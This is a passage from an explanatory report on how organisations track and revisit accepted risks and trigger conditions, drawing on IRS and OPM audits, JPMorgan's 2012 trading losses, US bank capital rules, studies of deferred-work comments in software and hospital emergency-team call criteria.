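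The IRS also has a form for accepting risk in business decisions of all kinds, the Risk Acceptance Form and Tool. According to the IRS's *Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Program* (2021), a chapter of its staff manual, managers can use the form to compare their options, explain their choice and keep a written record. In the IRS's information technology organisation, specialists prepare the form and management approves it.

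The table gives the review rules that applied when auditors examined each kind of record.

| Record | Purpose | When someone had to look again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security authorisation | Lets a system operate | Every three years, unless the agency monitored its security continuously |
| Risk-based decision | Accepts an exception to IRS security policy | Before it expired, after one year |
| Risk Acceptance Form and Tool | Accepts other risks, and some security risks | Every quarter, in the IT organisation |
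| Plan of action | Tracks a weakness until someone fixes it | At least every quarter, with extra checks when it was new, late or closed |

### Decisions without reasons, 2014

The IRS kept its risk-based decisions in what staff called a library, which TIGTA found was a spreadsheet of about ten columns with basic facts such as the missing safeguard and the date of acceptance. Some staff had filled in a much fuller template describing the weakness and the remedies they had considered, but the spreadsheet did not link to it. For other decisions, the only further record was a table in a security plan that could run to several hundred pages. The spreadsheet left out minor systems and anything still in development.

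TIGTA's auditors asked authorising officials to explain their recent decisions on moderate and high risks. Only one official supplied cost estimates or technical considerations. On one platform, the official had accepted 27 missing safeguards, including secure communications and the ability to identify each user. The executives in charge of cybersecurity told TIGTA that they were briefed on every decision, but they did not know the reasons for the decisions or what the alternatives would cost.

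An expiry date is less useful when nobody recorded why the risk was accepted, even if everyone observes the date. If an official accepted a weakness because the repair was too expensive, whoever renews the decision should check whether it is still too expensive. Without a record of the reason or the price, that person has to redo the analysis or renew the decision without it.

TIGTA recommended reviewing the decisions quarterly. The IRS agreed but committed to a review every six months, with an annual summary for its chief technology officer.

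### Twenty accepted risks, 2019

TIGTA examined the IT organisation's other acceptance process in *Information Technology Risks Are Identified, Assessed, and Reported* (2019). The auditors picked five completed acceptance forms to test in detail. All five had the proper approvals, but management had not reassessed the risks every quarter, as the organisation's guidelines required. The auditors then checked the reassessment dates on all 20 of the organisation's forms.

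Management had not reassessed 19 of the 20 accepted risks quarterly. For 16 of the forms, the reassessment had taken place, or was due, at least a year after management accepted the risk.

These 20 forms were the IT organisation's whole inventory, so the result has no sampling error. The 16 include both reviews that happened late and reviews that had not yet happened, and the two cannot be separated. TIGTA reported only the timing of the reassessments, so the audit does not show whether any of the risks had grown or whether reviewing them on time would have changed a decision.

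The guidelines made a central planning and risk office responsible for the quarterly reviews, and a timetable for them existed. The reviews did not happen because the office of the IT risk liaison, who coordinated the work, relied on staff in the individual functions and programmes to set the reassessment dates. In most cases the date on the form was a year or more away, so a risk owner could meet it and still break the quarterly rule in the guidelines.

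Incentives probably explain the contrast with the approvals. A manager who wants to keep using a system needs a signature on the form and will press for one. Nobody needs the reassessment in the same way, because the system keeps running without it.

Executive oversight had also stalled. The risk liaison drafted a charter in December 2017 for a committee of senior managers to oversee IT risks, but the chief information officer did not sign it until 4 April 2019, during TIGTA's audit. The committee first met a week later.

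TIGTA recommended that the IRS reassess every accepted risk each quarter, or at another reasonable point in the year chosen by the risk owner. The owner would still choose the date, but it now had to fall within the year. The looser option has some merit, because some risks hardly change from one quarter to the next, and people who have to sign the same form four times a year may stop reading it. But if a risk is equally likely to change on any day, the average wait until the next review is half the interval between reviews, or about six weeks with quarterly reviews and six months with annual ones. Few if any of the 16 slowest reassessments would have met even the looser requirement.

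The IRS agreed, and promised reviews "at the appropriate time frames".

### Late checks on plans of action, 2023

TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023) covers weaknesses that the agency plans to fix rather than accept. The IRS had created 12,089 plans of action since 2005, and 2,555 were still open in August 2022. Its central team had to review each new plan within 45 days, each late plan within 45 days of its becoming late, and each closed plan within 60 days of closure. TIGTA examined 401 plans and found that the team had not reviewed 291 of them (73%) on time. Of 282 plans that needed a closure review, 138 (49%) got it late.

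Only 12 of the 282 plans had the status "Accepted", so the second figure is not a failure rate for accepted risks. The other 270 concerned weaknesses that the IRS had recorded as fixed, so at least 126 of the 138 late reviews were checks on repairs. A closure review also has a narrower purpose than a reassessment. The reviewer confirms that the plan has the right status and that the documents justify closing it. For an accepted risk, this means checking the paperwork for the original decision. The team eventually completed all the required reviews.

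The audit provides more information about why reviews run late. The central team shrank from 16 full-time employees in 2016 to eight by November 2022, when about 1,800 plans were active, or roughly 225 per person. They also ran the process for risk-based decisions, and told TIGTA that they could manage only basic oversight. Until March 2023 they had no formal procedure for escalating a plan that broke the rules. More than 500 plans across the agency were past their due dates, including 23 for critical or high-severity weaknesses, four of which dated from 2017.

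The IRS's research and statistics division was late on 88% of its active plans of action. It had no procedure of its own for these plans and the equivalent of one and a half people to solve the technical problems. A group responsible for one of the agency's support systems, which had recently hired staff and written a procedure, was late on 30%. Staffing and a local procedure seem to help, though the two groups may also have had different kinds of weakness to fix.

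When a repair misses its due date, the plan's status becomes "Late", and the central team has to look at it. An accepted weakness no longer has an active plan, and the tracking system has no equivalent status for an acceptance whose review is overdue. Whether anyone reviews the weakness again therefore depends largely on the separate acceptance record and its date.

### Follow-up audits, 2024 to 2026

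In 2019 TIGTA had also told the IRS to document and approve the risk whenever it kept using old versions of software. The IRS set up a process and marked the work as complete in September 2021. Every month, product stewards, the employees in charge of each product, get an email about software that will be retired within 180 days. They must then accept the risk in writing or ask for the software's removal. On paper the trigger is well designed, with a clear condition, an automatic warning and six months to act.

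TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses Were Not Adequately Documented* (2024) revisits the IRS's written risk acceptances for ageing or unauthorised software. A report from March 2024 listed 939 pieces of such software running on the IRS network. The IRS could produce a written acceptance for three of them. It also produced 28 acceptance records for software that was not running on the network.

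The other 936 are not all missed triggers, because the list included software up to two years from its retirement date, some of which may not yet have entered the 180-day warning period. Even so, the IRS was running a lot of old software whose risk nobody had formally accepted, and a risk without an acceptance record has no review date. TIGTA blamed weak management oversight and the lack of a central database linking each piece of software to its acceptance.

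The IRS had closed the 2019 recommendation because it had created new policies, guidance and a website. The unit that approved such closures told the auditors, when discussing a different case, that it focused on policies and procedures. In that case, the IRS had promised to fix weaknesses on time, and the unit accepted a new procedure and a desk guide as proof that staff were doing so. The software case was not typical of the audit, in which TIGTA tested 20 completed corrective actions, judged 16 effective and could not assess two others.

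TIGTA's *Annual Assessment of the IRS's Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) collects results from two dozen audits, several of them relevant to review dates. Auditors examined 50 cloud systems and found that in 35 of them the system's owner was also its authorising official or that official's deputy. The person who wanted to keep the system running could therefore accept its risks and decide whether to renew that acceptance.

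In one case from the same assessment, the IRS missed its regular security reviews of Login.gov, a service that verifies taxpayers' identities online, because the responsible staff had not obtained access to the files they needed. Auditors examining the period from November 2022 to May 2023 found that a contractor's fraud-prevention tool had sent personal information to unauthorised locations abroad, potentially putting data connected with 613,407 sign-ins at risk.

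Another audit in the collection had a much better result. The IRS had begun requiring system owners to keep their entries in its system inventory up to date. As of February 2024, owners had updated 732 of 733 entries within the past year, and the last one was only slightly overdue. IRS staff can evidently meet deadlines across hundreds of systems, but updating an entry is much easier than reconsidering a risk and cannot lead to an expensive repair.

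The latest reports are about security in general. TIGTA's overall verdict on the agency's security programme is the title of its 2025 report, *The IRS's Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025*. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) that the IRS had dealt with 14 of 30 earlier recommendations on its financial controls, and that auditors had found five new problems, mostly in how it manages IT security. GAO also notes that the agency's workforce shrank by about 25% during the 2025 fiscal year. This could delay reviews further, since TIGTA had already traced delays to a shortage of staff.

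### Applying the figures to other organisations

Of the 20 acceptance forms, 95% failed to meet a quarterly review rule. A company that always reviewed its accepted risks on time, but once a year, would have done just as badly under that rule, and a company with no rule could not have failed. Failure rates from different organisations are comparable only if their deadlines are similar.

The samples also limit the comparison. TIGTA picked the 401 plans of action by judgement, and it states that results from such a sample cannot be projected even to the IRS's other plans. For the 2024 follow-up, it chose corrective actions with higher risks. The forms in the 2019 audit were a complete set, but they came from one part of one agency at one time.

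Auditors also depend on documents, which can make an organisation look better or worse than it is. For 67 cloud applications, IRS managers said they had done the security reviews required in the 2022 fiscal year but had not recorded them. TIGTA could not confirm that the reviews had happened.

The audits don't support a guess about whether other organisations review accepted risks more or less often than the IRS. A private firm might do better because it has more money or newer systems, but it could also do worse, since the IRS had written procedures, a chief risk officer and an auditor who published its failures, and many organisations have none of these. The causes of the IRS's failures are more likely than its review rate to recur elsewhere, because any organisation can let risk owners choose their own review dates or give too few people too many entries to follow up.

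### Expired authorisations at the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, had a similar problem with the authorisations that permit systems to run. OPM had no mature programme for continuous security monitoring, so its inspector general expected it to reassess and reauthorise each system every three years. In the 2014 fiscal year, 21 systems came due and OPM did not finish 11 of them on time. The inspector general's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) classed this as a material weakness, the more serious of its two grades of failing.

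Michael Esser, the assistant inspector general for audits, told a House committee in *OPM: Data Breach* (2015) that the 11 systems were nearly a quarter of the agency's 47 major systems. Two of them were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself, and two belonged to the division responsible for background investigations. Another, which tracked audit recommendations, belonged partly to the inspector general's office.

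Government policy required a valid authorisation for every system, and the inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down those without one. OPM shut none of them down. Esser thought a main cause of the delays was that a lapse had "no consequences" for a system's owner. The owner's office also had to arrange and pay for the reauthorisation, so letting an authorisation lapse saved it money and effort, at least for a while.

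Shutdown was not a very believable threat either, because switching off the two support systems would have disabled most of the systems OPM ran for itself. Esser proposed making compliance with the security rules part of each system owner's performance standards, a smaller penalty that OPM could actually impose.

In June 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen the personal records of millions of people. Esser told the committee that failing to assess a system thoroughly raises the risk of a breach, but the testimony does not attribute the theft to the lapsed authorisations. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that Esser blamed the breach on a "long history of systemic failures to properly manage its IT infrastructure". That history included incomplete inventories of servers and databases, faulty security scans and major applications that did not require staff to log in with an identity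 card. Any of these could have left OPM exposed even if every authorisation had been current.

By then OPM had stopped enforcing the dates. It had paused authorisation work while it modernised its systems in response to security breaches. In April 2015 its chief information officer issued a memo extending every authorisation that had already expired or was due to expire through September 2016, according to the inspector general's next audit, as quoted by the research blog beSpacific. This was an override, since a senior official knew that the dates had passed and moved them all without reassessing each system. The official's reason was that staff rebuilding the network had little time to assess systems that might soon be replaced. Esser supported the modernisation but wanted authorisations to continue, because the rebuilding was likely to take a long time.

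By November 2015, the backlog had grown to as many as 23 major systems without a valid authorisation, according to OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*. Federal News Network reported that the number was still 18 a year later, and Esser said that OPM was putting significant resources into systems it had neglected during the "2015 moratorium".

OPM tried to catch up with an intensive round of assessments it called a sprint. GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017) quotes the inspector general's criticism of the result. The auditors said that a system without a valid authorisation is much more likely to have undetected weaknesses, though it is not necessarily insecure. The assessors in the sprint lacked the accurate and complete information they needed to judge the risks, and the auditors thought the agency's network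 tests had probably missed weaknesses that a thorough test could have found.

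## Banks: trading limits and capital triggers

Large banks calculate their trading risk every day and compare it with written limits, so nobody has to remember that a review is due, as someone did at the IRS. The law sets other limits on banks. These are good settings for a re-evaluation trigger because the condition is a number, somebody measures it routinely, and somebody has a duty to respond. In 2012, managers at JPMorgan Chase could change both the limits and the way staff measured the risk. A 1991 US rule on bank capital left regulators much less choice.

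### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In the first three months of 2012 the traders roughly tripled the portfolio, to $157 billion in face value. Its positions were so large that people in the market nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the episode from emails, risk reports and interviews.

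One of the CIO's limits used value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty.

The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the bankwide limit was $125 million. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed VaR over both limits, and the bankwide breach lasted four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer received notices of the bankwide breach. The trigger had worked well up to this point, because the condition was clear, staff had measured it, and people with the authority to order the positions reduced knew about the breach within days.

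Dimon instead approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit, to $140 million. This was not necessarily an override, since a bank may examine a position and reasonably decide to carry more risk for a week or two. But the managers also knew that the CIO was about to adopt a new VaR model that would lower its figure. They expected this change in measurement to end the breach, and the traders did not have to sell anything.

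### The new risk model

The new model came into use at the end of January and cut the CIO's VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million, with no change in positions. Halving the VaR had the same effect as doubling the CIO's limit to $190 million, but no manager had to approve a higher limit. The traders used the extra room under the limit to buy more.

Banks have good reasons to revise their models, and the CIO's staff argued that the old one overstated the risk. But the office in breach had developed the replacement, and the bank's model reviewers approved it while the breach was putting pressure on everyone to finish. Staff ran the new model's calculation in spreadsheets they updated by hand. The bank's own inquiry later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

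In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model, which raised the CIO's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. That was well above the $95 million limit, so under the old model the CIO would have been in breach for much of the quarter in which it built up the losing positions. Anyone who both writes a threshold and chooses how to measure it could similarly avoid a breach by changing the measurement, including AI companies that revise their own capability thresholds.

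### More than 330 breaches

VaR was one of five risk measures that the CIO had to monitor. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisory levels between 1 January and 30 April 2012. The count includes repeated breaches of the same limits, so it does not represent 330 separate decisions to continue despite a breach. It also can't show how often trading limits fail in general, because nobody counted the breaches elsewhere in the bank that led traders to cut their positions.

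The most extreme breach involved a limit on credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier borrower. The limit capped how much the portfolio's value could change if spreads moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The CIO exceeded it by more than 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Its staff considered the measure a poor guide to the portfolio's risk and planned to replace it. They may have been right, but they didn't replace it promptly or comply with it in the meantime, so the bank reported on the limit for months without enforcing it.

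Another model, which the bank used to work out how much capital its regulators required, estimated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk officer in the CIO called the figure "garbage". The figure was an estimate of a very unlikely loss, so it came close to the final loss of $6.2 billion partly by luck, but it was still a strong reason to look at the positions again.

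The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's regulator, had much of the same information. It received regular risk reports that recorded the breaches and the effect of the new model, and the subcommittee criticised it for failing to follow them up. On 23 March, the head of the CIO ordered the traders to stop. By then the positions were too large to sell quickly without driving prices further against the bank, so stopping cost far more than it might have in January.

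### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 rule, called prompt corrective action, makes regulators step in while a bank still has some capital left. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything it had at the recorded value and repaid everyone it owed. Losses come out of capital first. Once it is gone, further losses fall on depositors or, in the United States, on a deposit insurance fund that repays most of them. The rule's main purpose is to protect that fund, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs.

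The rule sorts banks into five categories. The table gives each category's capital levels during the financial crisis, taken from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), and its main consequences. The two risk-based ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, counting safer assets at less than full value. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with total assets, however safe they are.

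| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
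| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must add stricter measures, such as making the bank raise money |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank that fails any one of the three tests falls below the top two categories and is undercapitalised. In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank with total capital of 9% and Tier 1 capital of 6% is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5%.

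These triggers leave little room for dispute. Banks report their figures every quarter, the law sets a consequence for each level, and a bank's chief executive cannot approve a temporary exemption.

### The rule in the financial crisis

The rule was not severely tested in its first fifteen years. Four US banks failed in 2004, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. More than 300 then failed by the end of 2010, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The fund began 2007 with about $50 billion and was more than $20 billion in deficit by the end of 2009.

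GAO followed all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Owners or regulators had dissolved 46 at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. The remaining 30, about one in twenty, were open and in reasonable health.

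Another 25 banks failed without ever appearing in the three lowest categories. The capital trigger came before 270 of 295 failures, or 92%, which is a high detection rate. But all 270 banks cost the insurance fund money, and their losses as a share of assets were comparable with those at the 25 banks that never set off the trigger. The comparison is rough because those 25 were generally larger, and it cannot show what the 270 would have lost if regulators had been free to leave them alone. Still, the similar losses make it hard to argue that the rule achieved its main purpose in the crisis.

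The warning came too late to be much use. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which left little time to write a recovery plan, get it approved and find investors during a financial crisis. All four federal bank regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the rule for such a steep economic decline. That describes what happened fairly, but it is a weak defence of a rule meant to limit losses from bank failures, because banks tend to fail in large numbers during steep declines.

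The trigger usually fired for the decision to close a failing bank, since regulators were required to review the bank and act, and they did. But they were late to reassess the earlier decision to let the bank keep making the loans that ruined it.

### Why capital falls late

Capital is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes only after trouble has begun. A bank that lends too much to property developers may look healthy for years, because the loans bring in fees and interest. When building slows, some developers pay late, so the bank earns less and has to set money aside for loans it doubts will be repaid. Its capital drops only when those losses exceed its earnings, and by then the loans may be worth far less than the bank's accounts suggest.

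Suppose a bank's accounts show assets of $100 million and deposits of $98 million. Its capital is 2% of its assets, so regulators close it under the rule. If its assets then sell for $80 million, the insurance fund has to cover the $18 million shortfall. The 2% trigger was meant to close the bank while its assets still covered its deposits, but the accounts overstated what those assets would sell for.

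GAO tested whether measures other than capital would have given an earlier warning. It built a statistical model to forecast bank failures one or two years ahead, using measures such as the share of troubled loans and how easily a bank could raise cash. These were important predictors, and they were better than capital at identifying the banks that failed without first becoming undercapitalised.

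More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average, before they failed. The law lets regulators move a bank into a lower category if it is being run unsafely, and a companion section lets them demand a plan from a bank with poor loans or poor management, whatever its capital. GAO found that regulators used these powers inconsistently. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank became undercapitalised or failed. Regulators were late to use their optional powers despite having early information, and the compulsory response, though prompt, relied on late information.

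GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require them to act earlier, and the regulators generally agreed. It also surveyed 29 specialists from regulators, industry and research, and 23 of them wanted to change the rule. In order of preference, they wanted to build a bank's riskiness into the categories, raise the capital levels, and add another trigger, such as loan quality. From 2015 regulators raised some of the levels and added a stricter measure of capital, but the categories still depended on capital.

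### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category until days before it failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they are repaid, so most of the loss did not reduce the bank's capital. At the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity.

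On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Prompt corrective action gives regulators up to 90 days to close a bank after it falls into the lowest capital category. This collapse took two days, so a lower capital ratio could have helped only if it had appeared months earlier.

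The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, led a review of the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

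Barr also said that when Silicon Valley Bank's internal measures showed too much exposure to interest rates, its managers changed the assumptions behind the measures and left much of the exposure in place. JPMorgan's CIO had done something similar in 2012.

The review partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a bankregblog commentary published the same day, counted the review's conclusions about supervisors among its most interesting and also its "most nebulous". The review needs to be read with some caution, because the Fed was explaining its own failure and Barr had taken office only in July 2022, after the policy changed. But the review's less flattering finding, that supervisors saw problems and responded too weakly, matches what GAO had found at hundreds of smaller banks twelve years earlier.

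### Discretion before 1991

The case for fixed capital triggers rests largely on what regulators did without them. In the early 1980s, many savings institutions, or thrifts, were running out of capital. Their regulator lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 4% in 1980 and to 3% in 1982, and let many insolvent thrifts stay open, hoping they would recover. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing more to lose, which gave them a strong incentive to gamble with insured deposits. Cleaning up the industry eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007), Congress created the capital-trigger rule to correct the weak oversight that had contributed to losses in that crisis.

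Regulatory discretion had worked little better for commercial banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. All three agencies had a wide range of enforcement actions to choose from and preferred to work with banks informally. That approach can suit a bank with a small problem and willing managers, but regulators can easily prolong it when closing the bank would be embarrassing.

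After 1991, regulators could no longer keep a bank open for years after its reported capital had run out. Regulators also told GAO that the rule makes closures more orderly and encourages banks to raise capital. They are not neutral, but the second benefit is plausible and would be largely missing from GAO's figures. The count of 569 banks excludes those that sold new shares to stay above 8%, which are the banks for which the rule worked best.

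The crisis figures are therefore a better argument for adding earlier triggers than for returning to discretion, because regulators still had discretion above the capital thresholds and often failed to use it. Earlier triggers would have a drawback too. The FDIC's problem list grew from 53 banks in early 2007 to 860 in September 2010, and most of those 860 never failed. A rule forcing severe measures on every listed bank would have caught many failures sooner, but it would also have restricted hundreds of banks that survived, during a recession when their customers needed loans.

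## Software comments and hospital call criteria: two counted failure rates

Programmers' and hospital nurses' records include triggers that worked as well as those that failed, unlike the inquiries into the Shuttle accidents and JPMorgan's losses. A note about a shortcut stays in a program's history whether or not anyone acts on it, and a patient's chart shows a dangerously fast pulse whether or not a doctor came. Researchers can therefore count how many of the conditions that came true led to a response.

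Neither setting involves a formal decision to accept a catastrophic risk. A forgotten shortcut usually makes a program harder to maintain, and nobody has decided to tolerate a patient's falling blood pressure. The conditions are also met every day, so staff get far more practice at responding than people waiting for one rare event, and they see far more false alarms. The failure rates are therefore poor predictors of how often triggers would fail for a spacecraft or an AI model. But most of the conditions are clearly worded, so the counts show how often people fail to respond even when there is little room to dispute whether a condition has been met.

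### Comments that wait for a bug fix

Technical debt is programmers' term for a shortcut that will need more work later. Programmers who knowingly take one often say so in a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) called it "on-hold" when the comment contains a condition, such as a bug fix in another program or a new version of a library. They found 293 on-hold comments among 5,806 comments from 15 open-source projects.

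One example, from Apache Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, reads "return type will change to AFS once HADOOP-6223 is completed". HADOOP-6223 is an entry in the project's issue tracker, a list of bugs and planned changes. The comment is a small re-evaluation trigger, because a programmer tolerated a flaw and named the event that should prompt a second look. Anyone can check the public tracker to see whether it has happened. Other comments are much vaguer, such as "TODO change to file when this is ready", which leaves later readers to guess what "this" was.

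Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, counted what became of such comments. They searched the full history of ten Java projects, about 4.5 million lines of code, and found 1,530 comments that mentioned an entry in the issue tracker, including 759 that developers had since removed. Two researchers separately judged whether each comment marked work that was waiting on the issue or only cited the issue as an explanation, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 133 as on hold.

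Developers had removed 93 of the 133 comments, 54 before the issue they referred to was resolved and 30 afterwards. The other nine referred to issues that were still open or that the project had decided not to fix. Forty comments were still in the code, and the awaited fix had already arrived for ten of them.

A trigger of this kind is tested only if its condition comes true while the comment is still there. That happened with 40 comments, and developers had removed 30 of them (75%) by the time of the count. About 53% of those 30 removals came on the day the issue was resolved, and 13% took more than a year. Those percentages fit 16 and four comments, which would mean that developers removed 40% of all 40 on the same day. Not all of the remaining ten were permanent failures, since developers removed four of them before the researchers could report them.

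Forty cases are too few for a precise rate, and all of them come from well-known Java projects. The researchers also left out test code, where *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) later found comments of the same type. The 42-day median life of on-hold comments is based only on those that developers removed, so it understates how long on-hold comments last overall.

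### What a deleted comment means

In the 2019 study, Maipradit and colleagues examined 286 removals of debt comments of all kinds and found that 58% had not fixed the problem. Often the developer had deleted the comment along with the surrounding code. If on-hold comments are similar, the 75% figure includes many cases in which nobody reconsidered the shortcut.

The count can also make developers look worse than they are. When the researchers reported the Hadoop comment, the return type had already changed and only the comment was out of date. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) describes a similar note in a Google project that stayed for over a year after someone had finished the work. Another Hadoop comment did point to unfinished work. It asked developers to mark some code as obsolete along with an older package, and the relevant issue had closed long before. The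 developers agreed to the need for action but thought the job was big enough to discuss separately.

Developers often miss these conditions because they aren't notified when an issue closes, especially in someone else's project. Some survey respondents in *Comments or Issues* (2024) said that debts recorded in comments get repaid by chance, when another developer comes across them. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022), five interviewees said developers open an entry in the issue tracker when they plan to fix something. Two said that a team that has agreed not to fix a debt usually records it only in a comment. Accepted flaws therefore end up where people are least likely to look, much as accepted weaknesses at the US tax agency dropped off the list of active repair plans.

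Software can do the monitoring instead. Phaithoon, Wongnil and colleagues (2021), in *FixMe*, built a program that finds on-hold comments, checks the issues they mention and notifies developers when one is resolved. In their motivating example, a programmer meant to keep a workaround only until a bug in the Mono project was resolved, but it stayed in the code afterwards. Eleven people tried the tool on a mock project and rated it 9.2 out of 10 on average, but the trial did not test whether working teams fix more of their technical debts with it. The tool also has to recognise on-hold comments. The classifier in the 2020 study found 70% of them, and about one in five of the comments it flagged was not an on-hold comment.

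Programmers could avoid the recognition problem by writing the condition as code that the computer can check, as *Executable Trigger-Action Comments* (2018) proposes. Its evaluation started from 572 notes containing words such as "when" or "once", of which 256 clearly paired a condition with an action. A stricter tool, mentioned in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2025), lets programmers attach a date to a note and breaks the program if the note is still there after that date, which makes the trigger harder to ignore than to respond to.

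### The MERIT trial

A hospital patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure often become abnormal hours before the heart stops. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team of intensive-care or emergency staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient meets written criteria. In Australia, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested whether these teams save lives.

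Researchers randomised 23 hospitals, assigning 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before, with a team only for cardiac arrests. Staff in the first group had four months of training before the six-month study period. The criteria for calling the team included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the other criteria.

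Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. Yet staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The main measure combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. It was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

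There are several possible reasons for the lack of effect. One is that staff seldom called for the patients who most needed it. The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that for patients who met the criteria and then died unexpectedly or had a cardiac arrest, call rates were similar in both groups of hospitals. Most of the extra calls were for other patients. Another possibility is that patients in the comparison hospitals were already getting help by other routes. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that in both groups about 90% of the patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive-care teams. It also notes that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria, so calling for every patient who met them would still have missed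 the rest. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during the trial across the two groups combined, which left less for the teams to improve.

In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the trial's data for evidence that calling helped. For every 10% increase in the proportion of calls that were early, hospitals had 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. But an "early" call was any call not associated with an arrest or a death, so a hospital with fewer arrests for any reason would tend to have a higher proportion of early calls.

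The 30% figure has the same weakness as an accident inquiry, because it covers only patients who became ill enough for intensive care. It leaves out patients who met the criteria but recovered without a call, and those whom a prompt call kept out of intensive care. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports an even lower figure with the same weakness. At one hospital, staff had fully followed the protocol in 12 of 144 cases (8%) that ended in a serious adverse event.

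### Counting every patient who met the criteria

*Responding to medical emergencies* (Bucknall, Jones and colleagues, 2013) started from patients' vital signs instead of the outcome. The researchers checked 1,688 patients in ten hospitals with established emergency teams, found 55 who met the call criteria at that moment, and notified the ward manager each time. The emergency teams reviewed none of the 55 within half an hour and only two in the next 24 hours.

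This is close to a complete failure of the written rule, but none of the 55 patients later had a cardiac arrest or an unplanned admission to intensive care. They were more likely than other patients to die in hospital (9.1% compared with 2.6%), though much of the difference seemed to come from patients near the end of life. Thirteen of them already had orders limiting their treatment. Fifty-five cases are too few to tell whether the ward staff judged most of these patients correctly or were lucky.

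Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) provide a much larger count in *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*. Research assistants audited 10,383 records, each covering one patient for 24 hours, on 36 wards in four Australian hospitals. The hospitals had three levels of alarm. The lowest called for ward doctors and senior nurses, the next for the emergency team, and the highest for the cardiac arrest team.

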